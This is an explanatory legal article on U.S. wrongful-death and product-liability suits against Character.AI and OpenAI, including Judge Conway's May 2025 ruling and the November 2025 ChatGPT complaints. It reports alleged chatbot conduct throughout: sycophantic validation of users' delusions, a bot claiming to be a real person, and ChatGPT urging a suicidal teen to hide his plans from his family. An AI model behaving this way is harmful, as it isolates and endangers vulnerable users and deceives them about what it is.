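# Raine v. OpenAI, Garcia v. Character Technologies and the later chatbot suits

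## The Garcia and Raine cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* are two American lawsuits in which parents blame an AI chatbot for their teenage child's suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI app, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a California state court in August 2025. No jury has heard either case. Garcia agreed to settle hers in January 2026, and the Raines' is still pending.

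Both families argue that the chatbot is a product with a dangerous defect, and they ask the courts to apply to software the product liability rules that judges developed for things like cars and power tools. Later plaintiffs have copied this approach. They filed seven more suits in California courts on 6 November 2025, and others have followed.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI users chat with "Characters", bots that play fictional people, celebrities or types such as an interviewer, and can write their own. Most of the public account of how Sewell Setzer III used the app comes from his mother's complaint, as Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a claim because the alleged facts, even if true, give no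 right to a remedy. (California state courts call this a demurrer.) A federal judge ruling on such a motion accepts the alleged facts as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion can continue her case but has not yet proved anything.

Garcia alleges that the company built the app to feel like messaging a person. Three dots appear while a Character "types", the replies contain noises such as "Uhm" and "Heh", and many Characters insist that they are real people if a user asks. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over.

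Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He exchanged messages with Characters posing as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly with ones imitating Daenerys and Rhaenyra Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and some of those conversations were romantic and sexual. His mother alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his room, left his school's junior varsity basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without the Daenerys Character. He also paid for the $9.99-a-month subscription. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, attributed his troubles to social media. Garcia can argue that a proper warning would have alerted the adults to the app, while a defendant can point to the diagnosed illness and social media as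 other possible causes.

On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and exchanged a few final messages with the Daenerys Character, whose replies asked him to come home to her. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet. She later agreed to drop Alphabet. She included Google because of its role in the app's history. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start their own company. Google supplied it with cloud computing from 2023, and in August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the start-up's model and rehired both men. Google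 argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it services does not amount to helping it do wrong. All the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred the claims and that the app was not a product. In May 2025, Conway rejected enough of these arguments for the case to continue.

Garcia's case ended before trial. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to the filing as quoted in the newspaper Dawn. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that Character.AI, both founders and Google settled this case and four others. The suits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen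 suicide* (2026), the Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the suit. That period ended in April 2026, and as far as is publicly known neither side has announced a final agreement. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change anything. No court has ruled on whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

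### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, first used ChatGPT as a general assistant. According to Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI, Complaint* (2025), he began using it regularly in September 2024, when he asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. He also asked about university admissions and, in October, the rules for teenage drivers.

Late that autumn Adam began to write about loneliness, and about feeling nothing after the deaths of his dog and his grandmother. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged how hard this was to share, then stated that many anxious people find solace in such thoughts. From January 2025, the Raines allege, ChatGPT gave him information about methods, sometimes with crisis resources attached. They quote a reply about his brother: "he's only met the version of you you let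 him see". When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note. Adam died on 11 April 2025.

His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Courthouse News called it the first known wrongful death suit against the company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a blog post the same day about safeguards it hoped to improve, including blocking harmful content and making emergency services easier to reach. OpenAI denies liability.

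The first complaint alleged that OpenAI had rushed a product to market and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. Eight weeks later, *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC and dated 22 October 2025, added the allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened its own rules on self-harm. ChatGPT had originally refused outright to discuss the subject. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with an instruction to give users "a space" in which "to feel heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". The same rules told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm, and the lawyers argue that these instructions contradicted each other and that no system could obey them all. On 12 February 2025, they allege, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its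 list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

They tie the second change to Adam's decline. His use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing is weak evidence that the change caused the decline. The lawyers measure the growth from January, so some of it may have come before the February change, and if Adam's illness was getting worse, he might well have turned to the chatbot more whatever its rules were. Their figures on what OpenAI could have known are harder to dismiss, if accurate. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, yet no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

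OpenAI had offered the explanation that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken over long exchanges. In the amended complaint, Edelson PC treats this as a real flaw but a distraction, because Adam's logs often show no warning at all, even in a first exchange. Whether OpenAI overlooked a weakness or chose to remove a rule also affects the damages the Raines could recover. They seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. Proof of carelessness alone would not be enough for these, so the Raines allege "conscious disregard" of the safety of young users.

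The Raines' suit makes seven claims, including two for strict product liability and two for negligence. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, so a jury examines the product itself. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the jury examines the conduct of the people who made and sold the product. On each basis, the Raines allege both a design defect (a flaw in how a product was designed, present in every unit, that makes it unreasonably dangerous) and a failure to warn (not telling users of a danger that the maker knew of or should have known of). In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect under strict liability by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the dangers of its design outweigh its benefits. If a court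 held that ChatGPT was not a product, the two strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims might survive.

The fifth claim invokes California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Raines argue that ChatGPT's replies amounted to encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California, and to practising psychology without a licence.

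The last two claims separate the parents' losses from their son's. In a wrongful death claim, the family sues for its own losses, here Adam's companionship, the support he would have given his parents in later life, and the cost of the funeral. A survival claim is one the dead person could have brought. As Adam's successors, the Raines use it to seek damages for what he suffered before he died and for smaller losses such as his ChatGPT subscription, along with punitive damages. They also want a court order requiring OpenAI to verify ages, obtain parental consent for minors, end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide methods, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

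### The two suits side by side

Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* lists Garcia's claims, which overlap heavily with the Raines' but are more numerous. They include negligence per se (proving carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent that kind of harm) and loss of filial consortium (a parent's claim for the loss of a child's company).

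| | *Garcia* | *Raine* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court, Middle District of Florida | San Francisco Superior Court |
| Governing law | Florida law on liability; federal law on free speech | California law on liability; federal law on free speech |
| Product | Character.AI: companion characters for role-play | ChatGPT running GPT-4o: a general assistant |
| Defendants | Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google; Alphabet at first | Three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors not yet identified |
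| Claims | Strict product liability, negligence, negligence per se, wrongful death and survival, loss of filial consortium, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices, intentional infliction of emotional distress | Strict product liability and negligence (each for design defect and failure to warn), unfair competition, wrongful death, survival |
| Lawyers | Social Media Victims Law Center, Tech Justice Law Project | Edelson PC; Tech Justice Law Project at first |
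| Outcome so far | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, May 2025; settlement in principle and dismissal, January 2026 | Pending in the coordinated proceeding |

The two cases rest on different arguments because the products differ. Character.AI offered companionship from the start, so Garcia could attack the app's basic purpose. The Raines have to explain how a homework helper became a confidant, so their lawyers emphasize features such as GPT-4o's memory of personal details and its sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user.

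Much of the resemblance between the cases comes from the lawyers. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm, began in 2021 by suing social media companies over harm to young people, and the Tech Justice Law Project brings cases for communities that technology products have harmed. Together they filed *Garcia*. According to their petition of November 2025, part of the record in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Tech Justice Law Project began preparing a first suit against OpenAI in the summer of 2025, building "in large part" on the findings and claims of the Character.AI case. It brought in Edelson PC, and the two filed *Raine* together. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the design of technology, gave technical help, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

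The partnership was short, and only Edelson PC signed the amended complaint of 22 October. The November petition confirms that the Tech Justice Law Project had left the case. By then it had rejoined the Social Media Victims Law Center to file the seven suits of 6 November. The two groups asked for a single judge to manage those suits and *Raine* together, and the San Francisco Superior Court granted the request in February 2026 over the Raines' opposition. The families' cases were still before that court when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) appeared on 1 December. The project, now called Tech Justice Law, had filed three more suits against OpenAI by mid-October (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

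The lawyers could reuse their theory in California, but Conway's Florida ruling does not bind the courts there. She is a federal trial judge, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district. In deciding whether an app is a product, she also applied Florida law, on which the Florida Supreme Court has the final say, while the Raines' claims depend on California's statutes and precedents. The First Amendment is the same in both states, but a California trial judge must follow the state's higher courts and the US Supreme Court in applying it, and may disagree with a federal trial judge.

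The Raines' lawyers can cite Conway's reasoning as persuasive authority to a San Francisco judge, who may adopt it. The ruling probably counts for more than a trial ruling usually would, because there is so little else to cite. In their November 2025 petition, the lawyers who had won the ruling described chatbot litigation as a field with "a paucity of appellate authority".

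## The May 2025 ruling: is chatbot output speech, and is a chatbot a product?

Character Technologies tried to end Megan Garcia's case before anyone gathered evidence, arguing that the First Amendment barred all her claims. The amendment restricts government, including a court that orders one private party to pay another for harm done by speech. The company also argued that Character.AI is a service and not a product, which would have defeated the strict liability claims. In her 49-page order of 21 May 2025, Judge Conway let the case proceed. She ruled that the app was a product for some purposes, but she did not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

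### The speech argument

The company argued that users have a right to receive what the Characters write, and it asked to defend that right for them rather than claim its own right to speak. A party to a lawsuit cannot normally rely on someone else's rights, but courts make exceptions, especially for sellers whose customers would lose out. Conway cited two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s. In one, a beer vendor challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. In the other, a lecturer who had given a student contraceptives defended the rights of unmarried people. Garcia wanted to restrict the distribution of Character.AI, so the company was in a similar position and could assert its users' rights.

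The users' right to receive speech helps the defendants only if the Characters' replies are speech. A large language model (LLM), software trained on huge quantities of text, generates those replies, and Conway found that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The defendants had relied mainly on analogies. They argued that talking to a Character is like talking to a computer-controlled figure in a video game or to another person on social media, and the Supreme Court had extended First Amendment protection to both video games and social media.

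Conway replied that the defendants had asserted that chatbots resemble those media without explaining how. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with the virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on state laws restricting how social media companies moderate posts, the majority reasoned that a company expresses something when it compiles other people's posts into its own product. A company that isn't expressing anything itself cannot use the First Amendment to object to hosting other people's speech. Conway concluded from these cases that speech must be expressive, meaning it communicates an idea, even an unclear one.

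Garcia had argued that the output lacked any intent to express a message. The defendants answered that courts ask about intent only for conduct, such as burning a flag, not for words. Conway agreed that the test comes from cases about conduct, but she reasoned that because courts use it to decide whether conduct is enough like speech to deserve protection, speech itself must be expressive too. Without this step, a readable sentence would count as speech simply because it consists of words, which is roughly her critics' view.

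Of the separate opinions in *Moody*, Conway used only Justice Amy Coney Barrett's to judge whether the Characters' output was expressive. Barrett wrote that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their own expressive choice. If they instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, and a language model determines what is hateful, Barrett asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made that choice. Conway thought that Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter". She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and the heading of the passage includes the qualifier "at this stage".

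The comparison is loose because Barrett was asking about software that removes other people's posts, whereas Character.AI composes new text. Her question was also about the speaker, while the company had invoked the rights of listeners. Conway did not explain why a listener's right should depend on a human choosing what is said.

Conway refused to end the case on the company's assertion that chatbot output is protected speech, but she did not hold that it is unprotected. The company could have raised the argument again once there was evidence about how the model works. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* accurately describes this as declining to rule. Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project went further than the order when they announced that the First Amendment "does not apply here". A finding that the output is speech would not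 have ended the case either, because a judge would still have had to decide whose speech it was, whether it fell into an unprotected category such as incitement, and whether claims about warnings and age checks restrict speech at all. The case settled in January 2026, before Conway could decide any of these questions.

### The product argument

Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product. The state's Supreme Court follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. That section's examples of products are all physical, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. In new kinds of cases, Florida judges look at the purpose of strict liability and at rulings elsewhere.

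Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Conway cited one case about a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing and another about the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, and the plaintiffs lost both. Courts have split over apps. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". In litigation over teenagers' alleged addiction to social media, a federal judge in California instead examined the platforms' functions one by one and found that some were enough like physical goods to support a product claim.

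Conway followed the second approach, relying partly on a Florida case. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the company's app had distracted the driver. The trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it conveyed. Conway also cited a recommendation to the same effect in a case against the dating app Grindr, but the parties had ended that case before a district judge adopted the recommendation. Neither is strong authority, and neither concerned software that writes its own text.

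Conway concluded that Character.AI "is a product for the purposes of Plaintiff's product liability claims", so far as those claims arise from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions inside it. She had postponed the question of speech, but she decided this one and rejected the company's argument on the basis that the app is a product. She did not hold that the language model, or anything a Character writes, is a product, although the Tech Justice Law Project reported that the LLM itself is one. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explained more carefully that Conway treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features.

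The lack of age checks falls easily on the design side of Conway's line, because it can be described without quoting any messages. She listed it with the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms programmed into the Characters. Sewell's harm still came through conversations, but she reasoned that these "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is generous to Garcia, because the app was rated for ages twelve and over at the time. An age check would have kept out a 14-year-old only if the company had also raised the minimum age or built a separate version for minors.

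The Daenerys Character's declaration of love to Sewell in their last exchange is much harder to classify. The words are expression, and a claim that they drove him to suicide resembles the failed claims about games. Conway counted the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. But Garcia can describe the same message as the result of a design that made Characters talk like people and insist that they were real. Training produces both a chatbot's general tendency and the particular line, whereas in a scripted game a writer chooses the line and an engineer builds the software that displays it. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as explaining that developers do not know precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others". If so, Character Technologies may be unable to tell a jury which design choice led to a given reply.

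One way to sort such a claim is to ask what change would have prevented the harm. If reminding the child that Daenerys is software or limiting time with the chatbot would have prevented it, the complaint is about design. The complaint is about what the chatbot may say if the harm would have been prevented only by the Character never expressing love. Conway did not need such a test at that stage and did not give one.

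All but one of Garcia's claims survived. On negligence, Conway found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She accepted that they never had custody of Sewell, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent someone's suicide. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. The deceptive trade practices claim rested on Characters that insisted they were real people, and the unjust enrichment claim on Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. The negligence per se and wrongful death claims also went ahead.

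Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress without letting Garcia amend it. Florida law requires outrageous conduct, which typically means offensive physical contact, and everything between Sewell and the Characters happened on a screen. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, not his mother, who was not there to witness it.

### The critics' case and the plaintiffs' reply

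The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) made the fullest criticism of the ruling in a brief filed the following month. FIRE argued that there is "hardly a more quintessential example" of speech than arranging words into an intelligible message. It said the rights at issue belong to the developers, who choose the training material and adjust the model until it produces what they want, and to the users, whose prompts steer each reply, and that nobody was claiming rights for the chatbot. It compared the developers to the organisers of a parade, who in an earlier Supreme Court case had expressed a message by choosing who could march. Barrett wrote only for herself, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different.

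The brief also described what could follow if AI output were not speech. A government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials, or order them to leave the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, out of their answers on military history. People also could not sue for defamation over a chatbot's false output, because defamation requires a false statement and the output would not count as a statement. This is a strong objection to a ruling that AI output is never speech. Conway did not rule that, but a later judge would find little in her reasoning to help avoid such a ruling.

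In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet cases, called it "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong" to find no speech in a string of words. In his view, the open question is who is speaking. He also thought the company was partly to blame because it argued only for its users' right to listen. That let it avoid admitting it was a publisher, which might have hurt it in a defamation suit, but it also gave up its strongest argument. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint, calling it surprising and unfortunate that the answer might be no.

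Goldman also disputed the distinction between design and content, arguing that designing an app is itself expression and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app conveys. He cited *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which a federal judge in Illinois, a month before Conway's order, rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The plaintiffs had argued that the companies could fix the defective features without changing any content. The judge compared this argument to telling authors not to end chapters on cliffhangers and then denying that the rule affects their books. Conway did not discuss the case.

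The Supreme Court has since weakened one of Goldman's arguments. He wrote that, "until we hear otherwise", the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. The ruling concerned sexual material, not chatbots, but it means the government can sometimes require age checks online.

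The critics' best support comes from older cases. For decades, American courts have refused to make publishers, broadcasters and musicians pay for what their audiences did. FIRE cites a Florida federal court's refusal in 1979 to hold television networks responsible for a boy's alleged addiction to violent programmes. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), a mother lost her suit against the publisher of Dungeons & Dragons over her son's suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court rejected a claim that an Ozzy Osbourne song had led a 19-year-old to kill himself, because the lyrics did not amount to incitement. Because *McCollum* is a California appeal ruling, it is more relevant to the Raines' case than it was to Garcia's.

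Garcia replied that she was suing over how the company built and sold the app, and called the company's approach "all or nothing". An app can be partly a service and partly a product. The plaintiffs can also distinguish the older cases on their facts. Osbourne finished his song before anyone heard it, and every listener heard the same song, whereas a Character wrote to one boy for months, responding to what he had just told it. That difference is real, but it does not help the plaintiffs on every point. FIRE noted that Garcia, in her complaint, blames the defendants for "what they said to Sewell" through the app. A plaintiff who attributes the Characters' words more firmly to the company also makes them look more like the company's speech.

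### The refused appeal

A defendant in federal court usually can't appeal until the case ends. Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately, which a judge can grant on a controlling and debatable question of law if an early answer might speed up the case. FIRE's brief supported the request, as did the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

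Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal on 15 July 2025. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would continue even if the appeal court reversed her, and that the appeal judges would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations, although FIRE had presented the issue as purely legal. Her refusal is consistent with her original view that nobody could say whether the output was speech without knowing more about it. The later settlement left her order in place without review by a higher court.

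### Section 230

FIRE argued for an early appeal, warning that the first ruling on a new technology can shape the law for decades. Its example was Section 230, the 1996 US federal statute that shields online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. In 1997, an appeals court read the statute broadly in *Zeran v. America Online*, and hundreds of courts then adopted the reading from that one ruling. Because of that reading, people harmed by a post on a social network can rarely sue the network over it.

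Conway's order never mentions Section 230, and she does not list it among the companies' defences. The likely reason is that Section 230 protects a company only when the information comes from another "information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When someone posts a threat on a forum, the poster is the provider. But the company's own model composes a Character's reply to a user's prompt, so the company is at least partly responsible for creating the reply and Section 230 does not protect it.

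Families suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 make this argument. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, they contrast a product that communicates directly with its users with "a passive repository for information". The law-firm blog *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* sets out the likely counter-argument, that a chatbot works more like a search engine, assembling its replies from information other people wrote. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it declares its love to a particular teenager, since nobody else wrote that message. Characters written by other users come closer to third-party content, but Garcia alleged that even those depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

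The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, wrote that the Section 230 defence does not apply to AI companies in wrongful death cases. The wording of the statute supports that view, but National Law Review expects some AI companies to try the defence anyway. To use it, a company has to argue that the words came from someone else, which conflicts with its best free-speech argument, that the words express its own choices.

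### Product or service in California, and later rulings

OpenAI has taken up the argument that Character Technologies lost. In its filings in the San Francisco cases, it calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", National Law Review reports. The families answer that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are product defects. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 1 December 2026) called the dispute a central question in the coordinated suits, which by then numbered 33.

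OpenAI could win the argument that ChatGPT is not a product and still face a trial. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that social media platforms were not products under product liability law. But she let the young plaintiffs' negligence claims proceed, finding that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment barred them. Judge Ethan Schulman, who is hearing the OpenAI cases in San Francisco, does not have to follow her ruling, but he may find it more persuasive than Conway's because it comes from his own state. If he agrees with Kuhl, the Raines would lose their two strict liability claims but not their whole suit.

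Schulman's cases have moved slowly. The San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order of February 2026 paused further challenges to the complaints, and Schulman was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases continued. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that his reasons concerned the overlap between the suits, not speech or product liability.

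Other courts have approached the speech question through defamation. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's doubts with a Georgia state ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. Adams saw "a new frontier for defamation law", but according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), she decided the motion on ordinary defamation precedents and left the AI-specific questions for later. Her ruling is in tension with the idea that chatbot output is not speech, since Starbuck must prove that Bard's output contained false statements about him, but it does not reject Conway's reasoning because Adams did not decide the constitutional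 question.

The Florida State University litigation may test that reasoning more directly. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one of the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. If the judge reaches the speech defence, a second federal court in Florida will have to decide whether a language model's words are speech, this time for a general assistant rather than a fictional character.

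## Defect, warning and negligence in the November 2025 suits

If Judge Schulman accepts that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs will still have to show that it was defective. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project set out how they would show this in seven suits filed on 6 November 2025 against three OpenAI companies and Sam Altman. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide, and the other three were brought by people who say ChatGPT caused them to have delusions.

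| User | Age and home | Plaintiff | Alleged harm | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23, Texas | His parents | Death | Los Angeles |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17, Georgia | His father | Death | San Francisco |
| Joshua Enneking | 26, Florida | His mother | Death | San Francisco |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48, Oregon | His wife, Kate Fox | Delusions, death | Los Angeles |
| Jacob Irwin | 30, Wisconsin | Himself | Delusions, 63 days in hospital | San Francisco |
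| Hannah Madden | 32, North Carolina | Herself | Delusions, psychiatric commitment, debt | Los Angeles |
| Allan Brooks | 48, Ontario | Himself | Delusions, damage to career and finances | Los Angeles |

The ages come from the Tech Justice Law Project's (2025) press release. The same lawyers' coordination petition gives Enneking's age as 32 in one passage and 26 in another. All seven suits make five of the Raines' claims: two for strict product liability, two for negligence and one for unfair competition. The four families also claim wrongful death. The petition lists a wrongful death claim for Irwin and Madden too, evidently by mistake, since both are alive.

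### The shared theory

The lawyers reused much of the text from one complaint to the next. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) for Brooks calls him "her" in places and once gives his surname as Madden. Like the Raines, the seven plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without enough testing and gave it features that made users dependent on it.

According to Brooks' lawyers, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that months of planned safety testing shrank to a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. They also infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o by asking one harmful question at a time, based on a document it published with its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions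 in those tests. Such tests could not reveal a weakness that appears only after hours of conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged later in August that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges.

The plaintiffs blame five features for users' dependence on ChatGPT: a memory that kept intimate details, a human-like manner, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking, and availability at any hour. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in Irwin's suit describes how these worked together. Irwin, who worked in cybersecurity, sent ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day about work in early 2025. That spring he began to discuss physics with it, and it praised his theories. Its notes on him recorded a break-up, a "severe emotional low" and his supposed invention of a faster-than-light drive. His lawyers allege that it used this information to mix praise for the theory with encouragement about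 his body and his love life. When he mentioned a talk with his mother that had "grounded" him, ChatGPT replied that she had looked at him as if he were still 12. Over two days in May he sent 1,460 messages.

Brooks' trouble began in the same month with a question about the number pi. He came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real. He also asked once whether he sounded delusional, and it replied "Not even remotely crazy". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later ran OpenAI's detection software on one of the conversations. Of the more than 200 ChatGPT messages in it, the software flagged 83 per cent for excessive validation and 86 per cent for unwavering agreement. Adler noted that the rate varied between conversations, so his figures describe a bad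 case and not GPT-4o's usual behaviour.

All eight plaintiffs, including the Raines, date the deaths and injuries to April 2025 or later. That April, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory and released an update that it soon withdrew, admitting it was "noticeably more sycophantic". Irwin and Brooks had their crises in May and allege that the withdrawal did not fix the problem. But Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so the theory the suits share with *Raine* has to rest on GPT-4o's ordinary design.

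Garcia's complaint overlaps with the November complaints mainly on the chatbot's human-like manner. She also attacked the lack of age checks and of filters for indecent content. Age checks matter little in the November suits, where Lacey was the only minor. The plaintiffs' lawyers need a defect that endangers adults, and sycophancy qualifies because flattery can mislead an adult as well as a child. Constant availability is the weakest of the features they list, because nearly every online service has it and it seems dangerous only in combination with the others.

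### Two tests for a design defect

California has two tests for a design defect, the consumer-expectations test and the risk-benefit test, and a plaintiff needs to win on only one. Both come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 ruling by the state's Supreme Court about an industrial loader. The consumer-expectations test covers any reasonably foreseeable use of a product, not only the intended one. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the benefits justify the risk.

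One of the Raines' allegations shows how the tests differ. Bloomberg Government reports that the family's first complaint alleged OpenAI had technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. As an example of the blocking, Brooks' lawyers say ChatGPT refuses to provide the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, because it is under copyright.

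The comparison adds little under the consumer-expectations test, because few users know or care how OpenAI enforces copyright. The Raines can argue more simply that nobody expects a homework assistant to urge a boy to hide his suicidal plans from his family. OpenAI can answer that the public has no settled expectations about how a chatbot should treat a suicidal user. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved this test for cases in which ordinary users can judge a product's minimum safety from everyday experience. A judge might well decide that crisis-detection software is too technical for ordinary users to judge and leave the jury only the risk-benefit test.

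The comparison is much more useful under the risk-benefit test. Under *Barker*, a jury is to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what consumers would have lost by it. The copyright block is evidence of feasibility, since OpenAI could already recognise one kind of request and refuse it. The Raines can add that OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, so the company already had a way to detect them.

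OpenAI responded publicly to the Raines' suit by saying that ChatGPT already has safeguards, such as referring people to helplines, according to Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025). In court it is likely to argue that refusing a request for the text of a book is different from handling a message about suicide. The book request is easy to recognise and refusing it endangers nobody, whereas a message about suicide may come from a novelist, a nurse or a person who badly needs to talk, and cutting that person off could do harm.

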